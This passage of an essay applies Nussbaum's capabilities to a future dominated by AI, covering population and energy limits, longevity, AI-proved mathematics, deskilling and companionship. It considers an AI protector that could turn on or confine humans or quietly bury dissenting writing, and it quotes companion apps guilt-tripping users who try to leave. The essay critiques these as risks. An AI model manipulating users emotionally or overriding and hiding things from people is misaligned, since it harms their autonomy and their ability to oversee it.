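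Yudkowsky also doesn't expect humans to be able to buy the sunlight. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it doesn't guarantee that a worker's output will always be worth more than the worker's upkeep. For example, people sent horses to slaughter once cars became cheaper than hay.

Yudkowsky and the optimists agree that keeping humanity alive would take relatively little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep all of us going, "if Something wanted to do that to us." In the old man's world, something does. But the energy needed is tiny only as a fraction of the total, and there might be other demands on it. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy demand grew steadily at 15% a year, the recent rate for AI, it would match the Sun's whole output in about two centuries. They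 list several things that could slow the growth. If demand did get that far, the light passing through every gap in the collectors would have some other use, and Earth's supply would depend on favour as much as the oil ruler's hospitals do, unless something bound the AI to maintain it.

### Children on a fixed share

Nussbaum's third item includes a choice about having children. With 8.2 billion people the shares in the table are lavish, but a fixed share shrinks per head as the population grows. At 1% growth a year, the time until each person is back to today's level is

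ln(share per person ÷ 2.4 kilowatts) ÷ ln(1.01),

which gives about 2,150 years for the 0.01% and 910 for Earth's sunlight. The first share is some 220,000 times larger than the second and lasts less than two and a half times as long. For the same reason, the result hardly depends on the inputs. A tenfold error in any of them moves the date by about 230 years. Clamons gives a lower total for Earth's sunlight, 122.4 million gigawatts instead of about 174 million, perhaps because it leaves out what the planet reflects, and using it would take off only 35 years.

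People at that point would still have as much power per person as we have now. About 320 years later, each person would have only the 100 watts that a body runs on, with none left for growing food.

Moving to other stars would delay this but not prevent it, because no one can travel faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith find that energy demand growing at 1% a year would exceed the supply from the fastest possible expansion after about 4,360 years, even if a civilisation captured the entire output of every star it reached. If humans had only a ten-thousandth of that output, their demand would exceed their supply about 900 years earlier.

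If humanity's share of resources is fixed, unlimited reproductive choice eventually conflicts with ample provision. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this problem for digital minds, which could copy themselves in minutes. They think that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would soon restrict the practice, either by issuing permits or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Human families grow more slowly, but over two thousand years the argument applies to them too.

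A limit on births needn't put anyone below Nussbaum's threshold, which is an adequate level of each capability, not the highest possible one. Two children per couple would stop the growth from compounding, and many people would consider that an adequate choice, though a couple whose religion called for eight would not. Enforcement is a worse problem, because forced abortion or sterilisation would violate bodily integrity, which the limit was supposed to leave intact. Under a bond, which is gentler, each family would have its own portion of the human share and divide it among its descendants, so large families would become poorer while their neighbours didn't. But the children of the eighth generation never agreed to this, and each of them is owed Nussbaum's minimum. Other people would then have to give up part of their own portions to top up these children's, which would revive the conflict.

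### Perhaps people won't want so many children

One can object that the population won't grow at the rate this calculation assumes. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), conclude that humanity is probably below replacement fertility this year, for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Prosperity doesn't seem to reverse the fall. Singapore is rich and has committed close to 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year, yet its fertility rate dropped to 0.87 children per woman in 2025.

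The reasons people have few children might change under AI. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child burdensome and childlessness easy. Tireless help with night feeds and homework, and a body that could still bear children at eighty, would remove some of the burden. Singapore's experience is a reason not to expect much from this, but no government has yet been able to offer either.

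There is also an evolutionary argument for continued population growth. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, note that children from large families tend to have more children themselves, partly for genetic reasons. When they included this in the UN's forecasting method, the projected population in 2100 was 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and still growing. Births have fallen since then, but selection works over generations, and a few years below the forecast don't refute it.

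*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that if nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group grows only when the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the fraction of them who keep to the group's ways, is above one. If women average 1.2 daughters and 80% of those daughters keep to the group's ways, the product is 0.96 and the group shrinks. The paper also finds that fertility is falling in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, and in all 16 groups into which it divides the women of India.

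The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, pass the test easily. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), they average five or more children, and at least 85% of the children join the church. That makes roughly 2.1 daughters per mother who join (2.5 × 0.85). There were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, and their number doubles about every 20 years. If that continued and they used today's world average energy per head, the Amish alone would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 550 years and 0.01% of the Sun's output in about 900. At last year's slower growth rate of 2.5%, it would take about 770 and 1,270 years.

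This is absurd as a forecast, since they would run out of farmland first. But a single group that keeps growing is enough to cause the conflict, and people who live for a very long time under a steady provider have plenty of time to produce one. Low fertility may postpone the conflict forever, but only if everyone keeps wanting small families, which the arrangement can't guarantee.

### Longer lives

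Medical care is mostly skilled work, and AI predominance would make skilled work cheap. Hospitals today ration the time of their nurses and surgeons. A hospital staffed by machines could give each patient their own nurse and send a doctor to their home at any hour, even for a vague complaint. Patients would still have to do their own exercise, but on the whole, health comes about as close as any capability on the list to being something others can provide.

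It is less certain how much this would lengthen lives. The Energy Institute notes that average life expectancy has risen from 47 to 74 in the past 75 years. Curing more diseases one by one would add rather little to that. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* cites estimates that a cure for cancer would add about 3.5 years, and that ending cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes together would raise life expectancy to about 90. The old man has already reached that age, so the many more years he expects depend on slowing ageing itself. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers say that life expectancy may stop rising by the 2040s, because death rates after 100 won't fall much. They are extrapolating from present medicine, and researchers better than any human might prove them wrong.

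The first item on Nussbaum's list is only a life "of normal length", which is awkward if the normal length changes. If most people lived to 300, someone who died at 90 for lack of a treatment would surely have died early, even though 90 would satisfy anybody now. The threshold would rise as medicine improved, and a provider that could extend lives far beyond 90 but didn't would arguably leave everyone below it. Someone who didn't want to live past 90 should still be free to decline the treatment.

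Longer lives would use up the human share sooner, but by much less than one might think. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, describe the benefit as more and better years for the same number of people. Gavrilov and Gavrilova modelled Sweden, whose population would have fallen by a third over a century without any change, and found that even radical life extension would raise it by no more than 22%. In some countries, longer lives would slow population decline more than extra births would. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, from December 2025, compares forecasts for 2050. Bulgaria would have 5.45 million people on the UN's projection, 5.88 million if fertility rose to replacement level at once, and 6.29 million if Bulgarians died at Japanese rates.

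Even if nobody ever died, long lives by themselves would use little of the share, which is exhausted by compounding births. If couples had 1.3 children on average, each generation would be 65% as large as the one before, and the total population could never exceed about 2.9 times the first generation. With two children per couple, the population would grow by the same number each generation instead of the same percentage, and Earth's sunlight would be enough for hundreds of thousands of years.

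### Safety from other people

A superhuman police force could probably make street violence very rare, because it could watch every public place and arrive before an attack began. Reliably meeting everyone's needs would also help, since nobody would have to look for work in a dangerous neighbourhood, as the labourer killed in Dhaka had to.

Violence at home is harder to prevent because nobody is watching. An AI could put sensors in every bedroom, which would stop many beatings, but plenty of people wouldn't want to live that way. It could also make leaving easy, which requires no surveillance. A woman who could move that same day into a guarded, furnished flat across town, with an income that doesn't pass through her husband, would be far safer than most women in her position today. Her husband may also be less likely to hurt her if he knows she can leave.

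No police force or budget can secure everything the item covers. The chance of sexual satisfaction usually depends on another person's willingness, which a supplier can't compel.

### Safety from the protector

None of this protects people from the AI, and it probably leaves them more exposed to it, because a system powerful enough to stop any assault could also attack people without anyone being able to stop it. Human police pose a milder form of this risk because they are few in number, disagree among themselves and need sleep. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, but much harder to design an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other" later on, when the humans are outnumbered and much slower.

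The longer people live, the more the protector's reliability matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that it turns on the people in its care or stops looking after them. Over a life of 80 years the risk comes to about 8%, which someone might accept in return for safe streets. Over a thousand years it is 63%, and the yearly chance would have to fall to about one in 12,500 to bring it back to 8%. Nobody knows how to estimate the real chance, which is part of the problem. A failure of the protector could also strike everyone at once, whereas a murderer usually kills one person and leaves others to call for help.

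Freedom of movement divides in the same way. People would have enough energy for travel, and neither bandits nor jealous husbands could keep them at home, but the AI could. It would have reasons for closing some places, as we close runways and the insides of power stations, and a few closures would leave people free enough. But if AI systems used most of the planet, most of it might be closed to humans, and a reserve set aside for humans would exist to keep them within its boundary. Most people might never come near the boundary, but that wouldn't show that they were free to cross it, just as a prisoner who is content in his cell still isn't free to leave. The old man could walk by his river every day for a century without meeting a fence, but his granddaughter might meet one if she went to see what the machines are building beyond the mountains.

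## Thought, imagination and play

Suppose an old man is learning Greek, which AI systems already read better than he ever will. He still has a real opportunity to learn, because nobody is stopping him and he has a teacher, free afternoons and every surviving text. But he may lack a reason to, depending on what he wants from it. AI's skill hardly matters if he wants to read Homer for himself. But if he hopes to restore the missing lines of a burnt scroll and be the first person in two thousand years to read them, an AI system will probably do it before he knows enough Greek to try.

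If machines outperformed people at everything, people could still enjoy activities they do mainly for their own sake, such as singing in a choir. They would lose most of their reason for doing things valued for the result, such as developing vaccines. Sometimes they would lose the opportunity as well, since nobody can discover what is already known. Nussbaum's wording is fairly reassuring here, because neither her item on play nor her item on thought requires anyone to be the best or the first.

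### Games against better players

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole, which one can describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the efficient ways of doing it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The golfer accepts those rules because they make playing golf possible.

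If Suits is right that players choose to forgo more efficient ways of reaching a game's goal, games should survive superior machines, which would only give players another method to forgo. People still run marathons, for example, even though motorbikes are faster.

Chess is the longest-running test of whether people will keep playing a game that machines play better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for many years a program on an ordinary phone has been able to beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures suggest that a generation of being outplayed by computers didn't put people off chess. They don't show that computers made it more attractive, because many of the accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in a lot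 of beginners.

Players have also defended the obstacles. Chess sites ban computer help in ordinary games and close the accounts of people who use it. Suits would say that these people aren't playing chess, so they can't win. In freestyle chess, organisers shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes memorised computer analysis of the opening nearly useless.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a later program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had barely changed for decades, then rose suddenly and markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before,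 and those moves were more often good.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 750,000 moves by professional Go players and found that play improved most early in the game and among younger players. Human moves also came to match the AI program's suggestions more closely, so some of the improvement may be memorization. A player who valued the opening as a form of self-expression might not think stronger play worth giving that up.

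Lee retired in 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat, and he later said that he could no longer enjoy the game. AlphaGo changed little for amateurs, who had always known that stronger players could beat them. But for the few people at the top, being the best human player had meant being the best player of any kind. Lee could still play whenever he liked, but he had also wanted to be the best, and AlphaGo put that out of his reach. He has since started designing board games.

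Professionals lose motivation for other reasons too. Magnus Carlsen gave up the world chess title in 2022 because he didn't much enjoy championship matches and had little to gain from another. He still competes, often in freestyle chess.

Suits ends his book with a Utopia much like the old man's world. Machines supply everything and have answered every scientific question, so there is nothing left to do except play. One citizen is bored and wants to build houses, and another wants to look for truths already stored in the computers. They can, but carpentry and science have become games. Suits then imagines these people deciding that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and they finally outlaw the computers.

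### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians have come closest to this experience so far. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

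In August, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Later accounts were gloomier. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist in Texas, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof, saw ChatGPT solve it on the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was.

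Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved her life's problem. A month later, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed in 2009. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes his satisfaction that the conjecture was true, awe at the new situation, disappointment that humans hadn't got there first, and fatigue. Only the disappointment is about who proved it first. That loss is real, and no supplier can restore it, because any human proof would now come after the AI's.

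Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the news to waking to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone, though Yates had never expected to climb it. A famous open problem gives shape to a subject even for people who will never solve it, and they lose that when it is solved.

### Understanding a proof that someone else found

Many mathematicians answer that the point of their work was always understanding, not theorems. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston, who measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly". Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. Thurston was writing in 1994, which counts against the cynics who say mathematicians adopted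 this view when it became convenient. Xena adds that prize-winning proofs have long brought new understanding along with the theorem.

By this standard, the Riemann proof has so far given people very little. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day, but no human has read it through. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to about 60,000 pages. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

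In 1999 the logician Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could settle any mathematical question typed into it, as *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) recounts. Mathematicians would get every answer, but without the methods, distinctions and links to other problems that proofs also provide. Something similar happened recently with elliptic curves, which are equations that number theorists rank by how rich a supply of solutions they have. When two mathematicians found a curve of rank 29, they explained the geometry behind it. Curves of rank 30 and 31 then appeared as bare equations, and Xena reports that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, complained that nobody had really learned anything from them.

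*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, goes further and argues that a proof ought to be something people can grasp and share. Their best reason is that a proof lets you believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle you can go through it yourself. Whether an unreadable proof should be called a proof seems to me a minor question, since the theorem is true either way. The point about taking someone's word matters more in the old man's world, because people who can't follow the reasoning have to trust whoever ran the check.

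None of this has to be permanent. By the time news about Aaronson's conjecture came out, human experts already understood the proof, and four of them had written an exposition of it. Also in November, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the network of lowest total weight connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from AI. Their own part was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

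AI may soon do that part better as well. Tao expects AI's writing to improve, and worries that it could become too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, it usually shows, in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers know to slow down there. Polished text can make every step look equally easy, which makes it pleasant to read but hard to learn from. A good enough AI could presumably leave in the signs of difficulty. But it still couldn't understand the proof for someone else, just as it couldn't do the old man's swimming for him. Like singing in the choir, understanding is something people can still do for themselves even when AI does it better.

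This part of thought also needs a willing teacher. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she asked one of OpenAI's models to state what a key part of the construction achieved. Before the October release, OpenAI had been holding a large number of results that nobody outside could study. A preserved humanity would be in this position with nearly all new knowledge. Unless something obliged the AI systems to publish and explain their results, people would understand only as much of the world as the systems chose to let them. This part of thought is therefore favour-dependent, even without censorship.

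Some mathematicians have done roughly what Suits predicted. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics can make an "AI-free" commitment to give up AI in their research entirely. In a statement after the October release, the association objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. Aaronson rejects the demand that nobody spoil the fun. He argues that anyone may try to solve open problems, that nobody could enforce such a ban, and that its supporters haven't shown it would benefit the public and not only mathematicians' careers.

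Suits's house-builders were fooling themselves that their work was needed, because a roof keeps off the rain whoever made it. People who want humans to understand mathematics needn't be making that mistake, since a proof enlightens nobody until someone understands it. The wish to be *needed* is harder to satisfy. An AI could leave some problems for people to solve. Where the answer might cure a disease, people would die because of the delay. Where it wouldn't, people would probably guess that the AI had left the discoveries for them, and enjoy them less.

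Nussbaum's item on thought doesn't cover the loss of being needed. A person who understands deep mathematics and writes proofs that a machine has already found is still using an educated mind on work they chose. If being needed belongs anywhere on the list, it belongs under the tenth item, with recognition among fellow workers.

### Whether the skill survives

The discussion so far assumes that people still have trained minds. Nussbaum accepts that an ability may fade without use, and people have less reason to use their own abilities when help is always available.

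The best-known experiment took place in a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. During practice, the chatbot group solved 48% more problems than the students without AI, and the hint group solved 127% more. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without it, while the hint group scored about the same as those students. The chatbot group didn't notice that they had learned less. The trial covered four sessions in one school and used a model that is now old, so it doesn't show what years of such help would do.

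Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and wasn't significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who simply had it write the code. The trial was small and covered a single task, and participants took the quiz straight afterwards.

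The evidence on writing is weaker. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues used electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups, but they may not have written much of it themselves. Their recordings also showed weaker connections between brain regions, which is a measure of effort more than of skill. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which they swapped methods.

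These were all learners. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and some in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. Still, the fall appeared within three months, which is a very short time for experts to lose skill.

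Zepf and Colley (2025), in *Human Authenticity and Flourishing in an AI-Driven World*, cite laboratory work finding that people who store information outside their heads and then unexpectedly lose access to it can do worse than people who relied on memory throughout. Humans who relied on an AI that could withdraw its help at will could face a similar risk.

AI can also build skill. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson in a well-taught class and another from an AI tutor, and half had the AI lesson first. The tutor revealed its solutions one step at a time and worked from answers that the teachers had written. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, typically in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons, tested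 students immediately afterwards, and took place at a university whose students are unusually good at studying.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with less privileged pupils in Nigeria. Six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher in the room raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for a school programme. The comparison pupils had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours or the teacher. Ratti and Graves mention tutoring systems as a direct influence on this capability, because they can bring teaching to people who would otherwise live too far away to get it.

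A preserved humanity could therefore have excellent schooling, if someone designed the AI to teach people instead of doing their work. Tao wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians, because the purpose of the training isn't to produce correct homework. Nussbaum permits compulsory schooling, so limiting children's use of AI in this way would fit her theory.

Among adults, game-players may keep their skills better than professionals do. Chess players get thousands of hours of unaided practice because the game requires them to turn the computer off. A doctor treating a patient would be wrong to refuse a better instrument, so the doctor's unaided skill decays. People in a world run by AI might therefore keep every ability that they can turn into a sport or an art, and lose the ones that used to matter most. They could easily lose the ability to check what the AI systems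 are doing, unless someone finds a way to make checking enjoyable.

### Speech that nobody has to hear

Nussbaum's item on thought also includes guarantees of free artistic and political expression. Pamphlets would pose little threat to an AI government, so it could be more tolerant than any human one. The old man could write against the dam every week without being censored.

A person who is free to write in a world run by AI might still have no readers. That doesn't by itself make him unfree. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems and saw about ten of them in print, and she was surely able to make works of her own choosing. But a person who has no way to reach an audience has less than most people mean by free speech.

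Human work could lose its audience to the sheer quantity of AI work. Tao warns that AI-written proofs will overwhelm the volunteers who referee mathematical papers, and a careful human paper in the same pile would wait just as long. Human work could also lose its audience because people like AI work better. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) found that ordinary readers couldn't reliably tell poems by famous poets from a chatbot's imitations, and liked the imitations better, though expert readers might have judged them differently. The same ordinary readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI. So people may go on wanting human work as long as they can tell which it is, just as crowds follow Carlsen's chess games even though far stronger games between computers are free to watch.

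People can still attract an audience. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that when mathematicians met at London's Royal Society in October to discuss AI, the lecture hall was packed and over 750 people watched online.

An AI system that chose what everyone saw could keep a pamphlet from its readers without banning it, by ranking it ten thousandth in every list. The author would find this hard to prove, because most pamphlets would rank that low on merit. Under Pettit's two conditions, a writer's freedom to reach people would have to cover an article against a dam as well as a poem about a river, and it shouldn't depend on the system continuing to allow it. Printing presses and meeting halls that humans ran for themselves would help meet both conditions and would cost almost nothing.

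People can also be heard without getting what they ask for. In September an advisory group of senior mathematicians asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models and to responsibly release the results they already had. OpenAI published its 372 results a week later, on the group's recommendation, but the companies were still announcing new proofs at the end of November. The mathematicians had spoken freely to people who listened and could answer them, and they got roughly half of what they asked for. Similarly, the old man's neighbours might all read his pamphlet and agree with it, and the dam might still be built.

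## Emotions, companionship and equal worth

Suppose the old man marries again and his second wife dies before him. He grieves for her, his daughter comes to stay, and a neighbour sits with him in the evenings. They don't need an AI's permission for any of this, and an AI can't do it for them. The same is true of much of the fifth item on Nussbaum's list, emotions, and of the first half of the seventh, living with other people and caring about them. Both need free time, places to meet and some privacy, and a preserved humanity could have plenty of the first two. The second half of the seventh item is harder to provide because it requires others to treat a person as a being of equal worth, and in this world those others include the AIs that hold most of the power.

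Even the emotions depend partly on other people. Nussbaum's list includes justified anger, and people who are angry about an injustice usually want something from whoever did it, such as an explanation or an apology. If the new dam floods the graveyard, the old man may be furious and get neither. The list also includes gratitude, which can be hard to tell from flattery when people depend on favour for their supplies.

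The item also rules out an emotional life stunted by fear. Ample provision would end the fear of hunger or debt, and a soothing AI companion might calm people's fear of the AI itself. That calm wouldn't be enough for Nussbaum, who holds that a government hasn't given people capability security if it "bewitches people into believing they are secure when they are not".

### What people would still need each other for

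Much affection grows out of practical need. Neighbours become friends when one lends the other a ladder, and grown children see more of a parent who can't drive. AI would provide most of this help, and do it better, so people would have fewer occasions for kindness. Some relationships would improve, because couples who could each live comfortably alone would stay together only if they wanted to. Some needs would also remain. An old man may want his daughter to forgive him, which nobody else can do. He may also want to talk about his late wife with a neighbour who danced at their wedding, even if an AI has recordings of her that are better than the neighbour's memories.

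Children might lose more than adults. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that having no trusted adult outside the family stood out among the factors linked to having none of the kinds of friendship Gallup asked about. The link held after Gallup controlled for country, age, gender and how well the young people got on with their parents. It may not be causal, since a withdrawn child may find it hard both to make friends and to trust a coach. But teachers, coaches and employers are the sort of adults whose work AI would take over.

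### The skills of caring

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the word "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will hand so much work to AI that they forget how to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose their capacity to care, which would be worse than losing knowledge. To care about something, in Rousse's sense, is to be involved in it and have it matter to you. This takes skills that fade without practice.

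Rousse describes four. Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something you weren't looking for, as when you fall in love or notice that a neighbour's curtains have been shut all day. Articulation means putting a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on. Rousse's examples include the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women organise against treatment they had struggled to name. Commitment under uncertainty means devoting yourself to a person or a project without a guarantee that it will work out, or that you will still want it in ten years. Coordination is the everyday practice of making requests and promises, and putting things right after someone breaks a promise.

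A helpful AI can take away people's chances to practise all of these capabilities. It can choose whom you meet, draft the difficult letter, recommend the safest option and arrange the visit so that nobody has to ask. Rousse calls this catering and contrasts it with the behaviour of a good parent or teacher, who tries to help the other person act independently and sometimes refuses a request for that reason.

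The argument is conceptual and offers no data, and history gives some grounds for doubt. For centuries, rich families had staff to write their letters and arrange their visits, and they don't seem to have loved or quarrelled any less than other people. The comparison is imperfect, because these families still had to deal with their staff, who were people. Coordination looks the most vulnerable of the four skills, because someone who never has to ask a favour gets little practice at it. Commitment looks safer. An AI might tell a couple that their marriage has a one-in-three chance of lasting, but couples already marry knowing that many marriages fail.

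If Rousse is right, the other capabilities would suffer along with the emotions. Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be pointless if people slept through life and never used them, and a population that had stopped caring about anything would be in nearly that position.

Rousse wants designers to build AI that gives people practice in these skills. A preserved humanity might have no say over the design, but people could choose to keep relying on each other for some things, as the Amish do. Many Amish go without commercial insurance, and neighbours rebuild a barn that burns down. They still use hospitals, so they don't insist on relying on each other for everything. An AI would only have to leave such a community alone, but the community would have to keep its members from taking the easier option.

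### AI companions and loneliness

Many people with less to do for one another might turn to AI for company, and some young people already have. In the Gallup survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too. Gault reports that almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, but only 12% of young people in Poland did. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but Gallup warns that the survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to use AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

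Experiments can give better evidence because they assign people to the chatbot at random. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, they either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and chatting with Sam left students in a better mood than keeping the journal, but it didn't reduce their loneliness any more than the journal did.

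Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the thesis version of the study, calls this initial evidence. It should be treated with caution because, as De Freitas (2026) points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. In De Freitas's earlier experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief was momentary. People felt it again each day for a week, but it didn't build up.

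A larger trial makes it less likely that momentary relief would be good enough, even in a world where AI companions were always available, because people came to want the company more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. At first, people found the eager versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4. Meanwhile, people's sadness when the conversations ended grew, and it grew faster with the eager versions. The four weeks brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

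In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with either the companion app Replika or word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in their relationships.

More worryingly, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of a four-week trial, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But this is also a correlation, because all 981 participants had a chatbot and chose how long to talk to it beyond a five-minute minimum. Something else, such as a bad month, could have made people both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

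These trials used AI that is now old, for minutes a day, among people who had other people around them the rest of the time. A much better AI companion might do more for loneliness, but that depends on why human company helped. In the student trial, participants were more likely to return support from a human partner than from Sam. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that feeling less lonely depends partly on being able to care for someone else. If so, a more skilful listener wouldn't help much, because people would still lack someone who needs them.

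Companies already exploit this. De Freitas cites an audit in which five companion apps put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" The lines appeal to the urge to look after someone, but if the app has no feelings, nobody benefits from the care. A digital mind with real needs could benefit. Shulman and Bostrom note that people could build minds with wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that somebody press a certain red button at least once. Presumably people could also build a mind that wanted the old man to visit it on Thursdays. It would really need him, though he might enjoy the visits less if he suspected that someone had built it to give him something to do.

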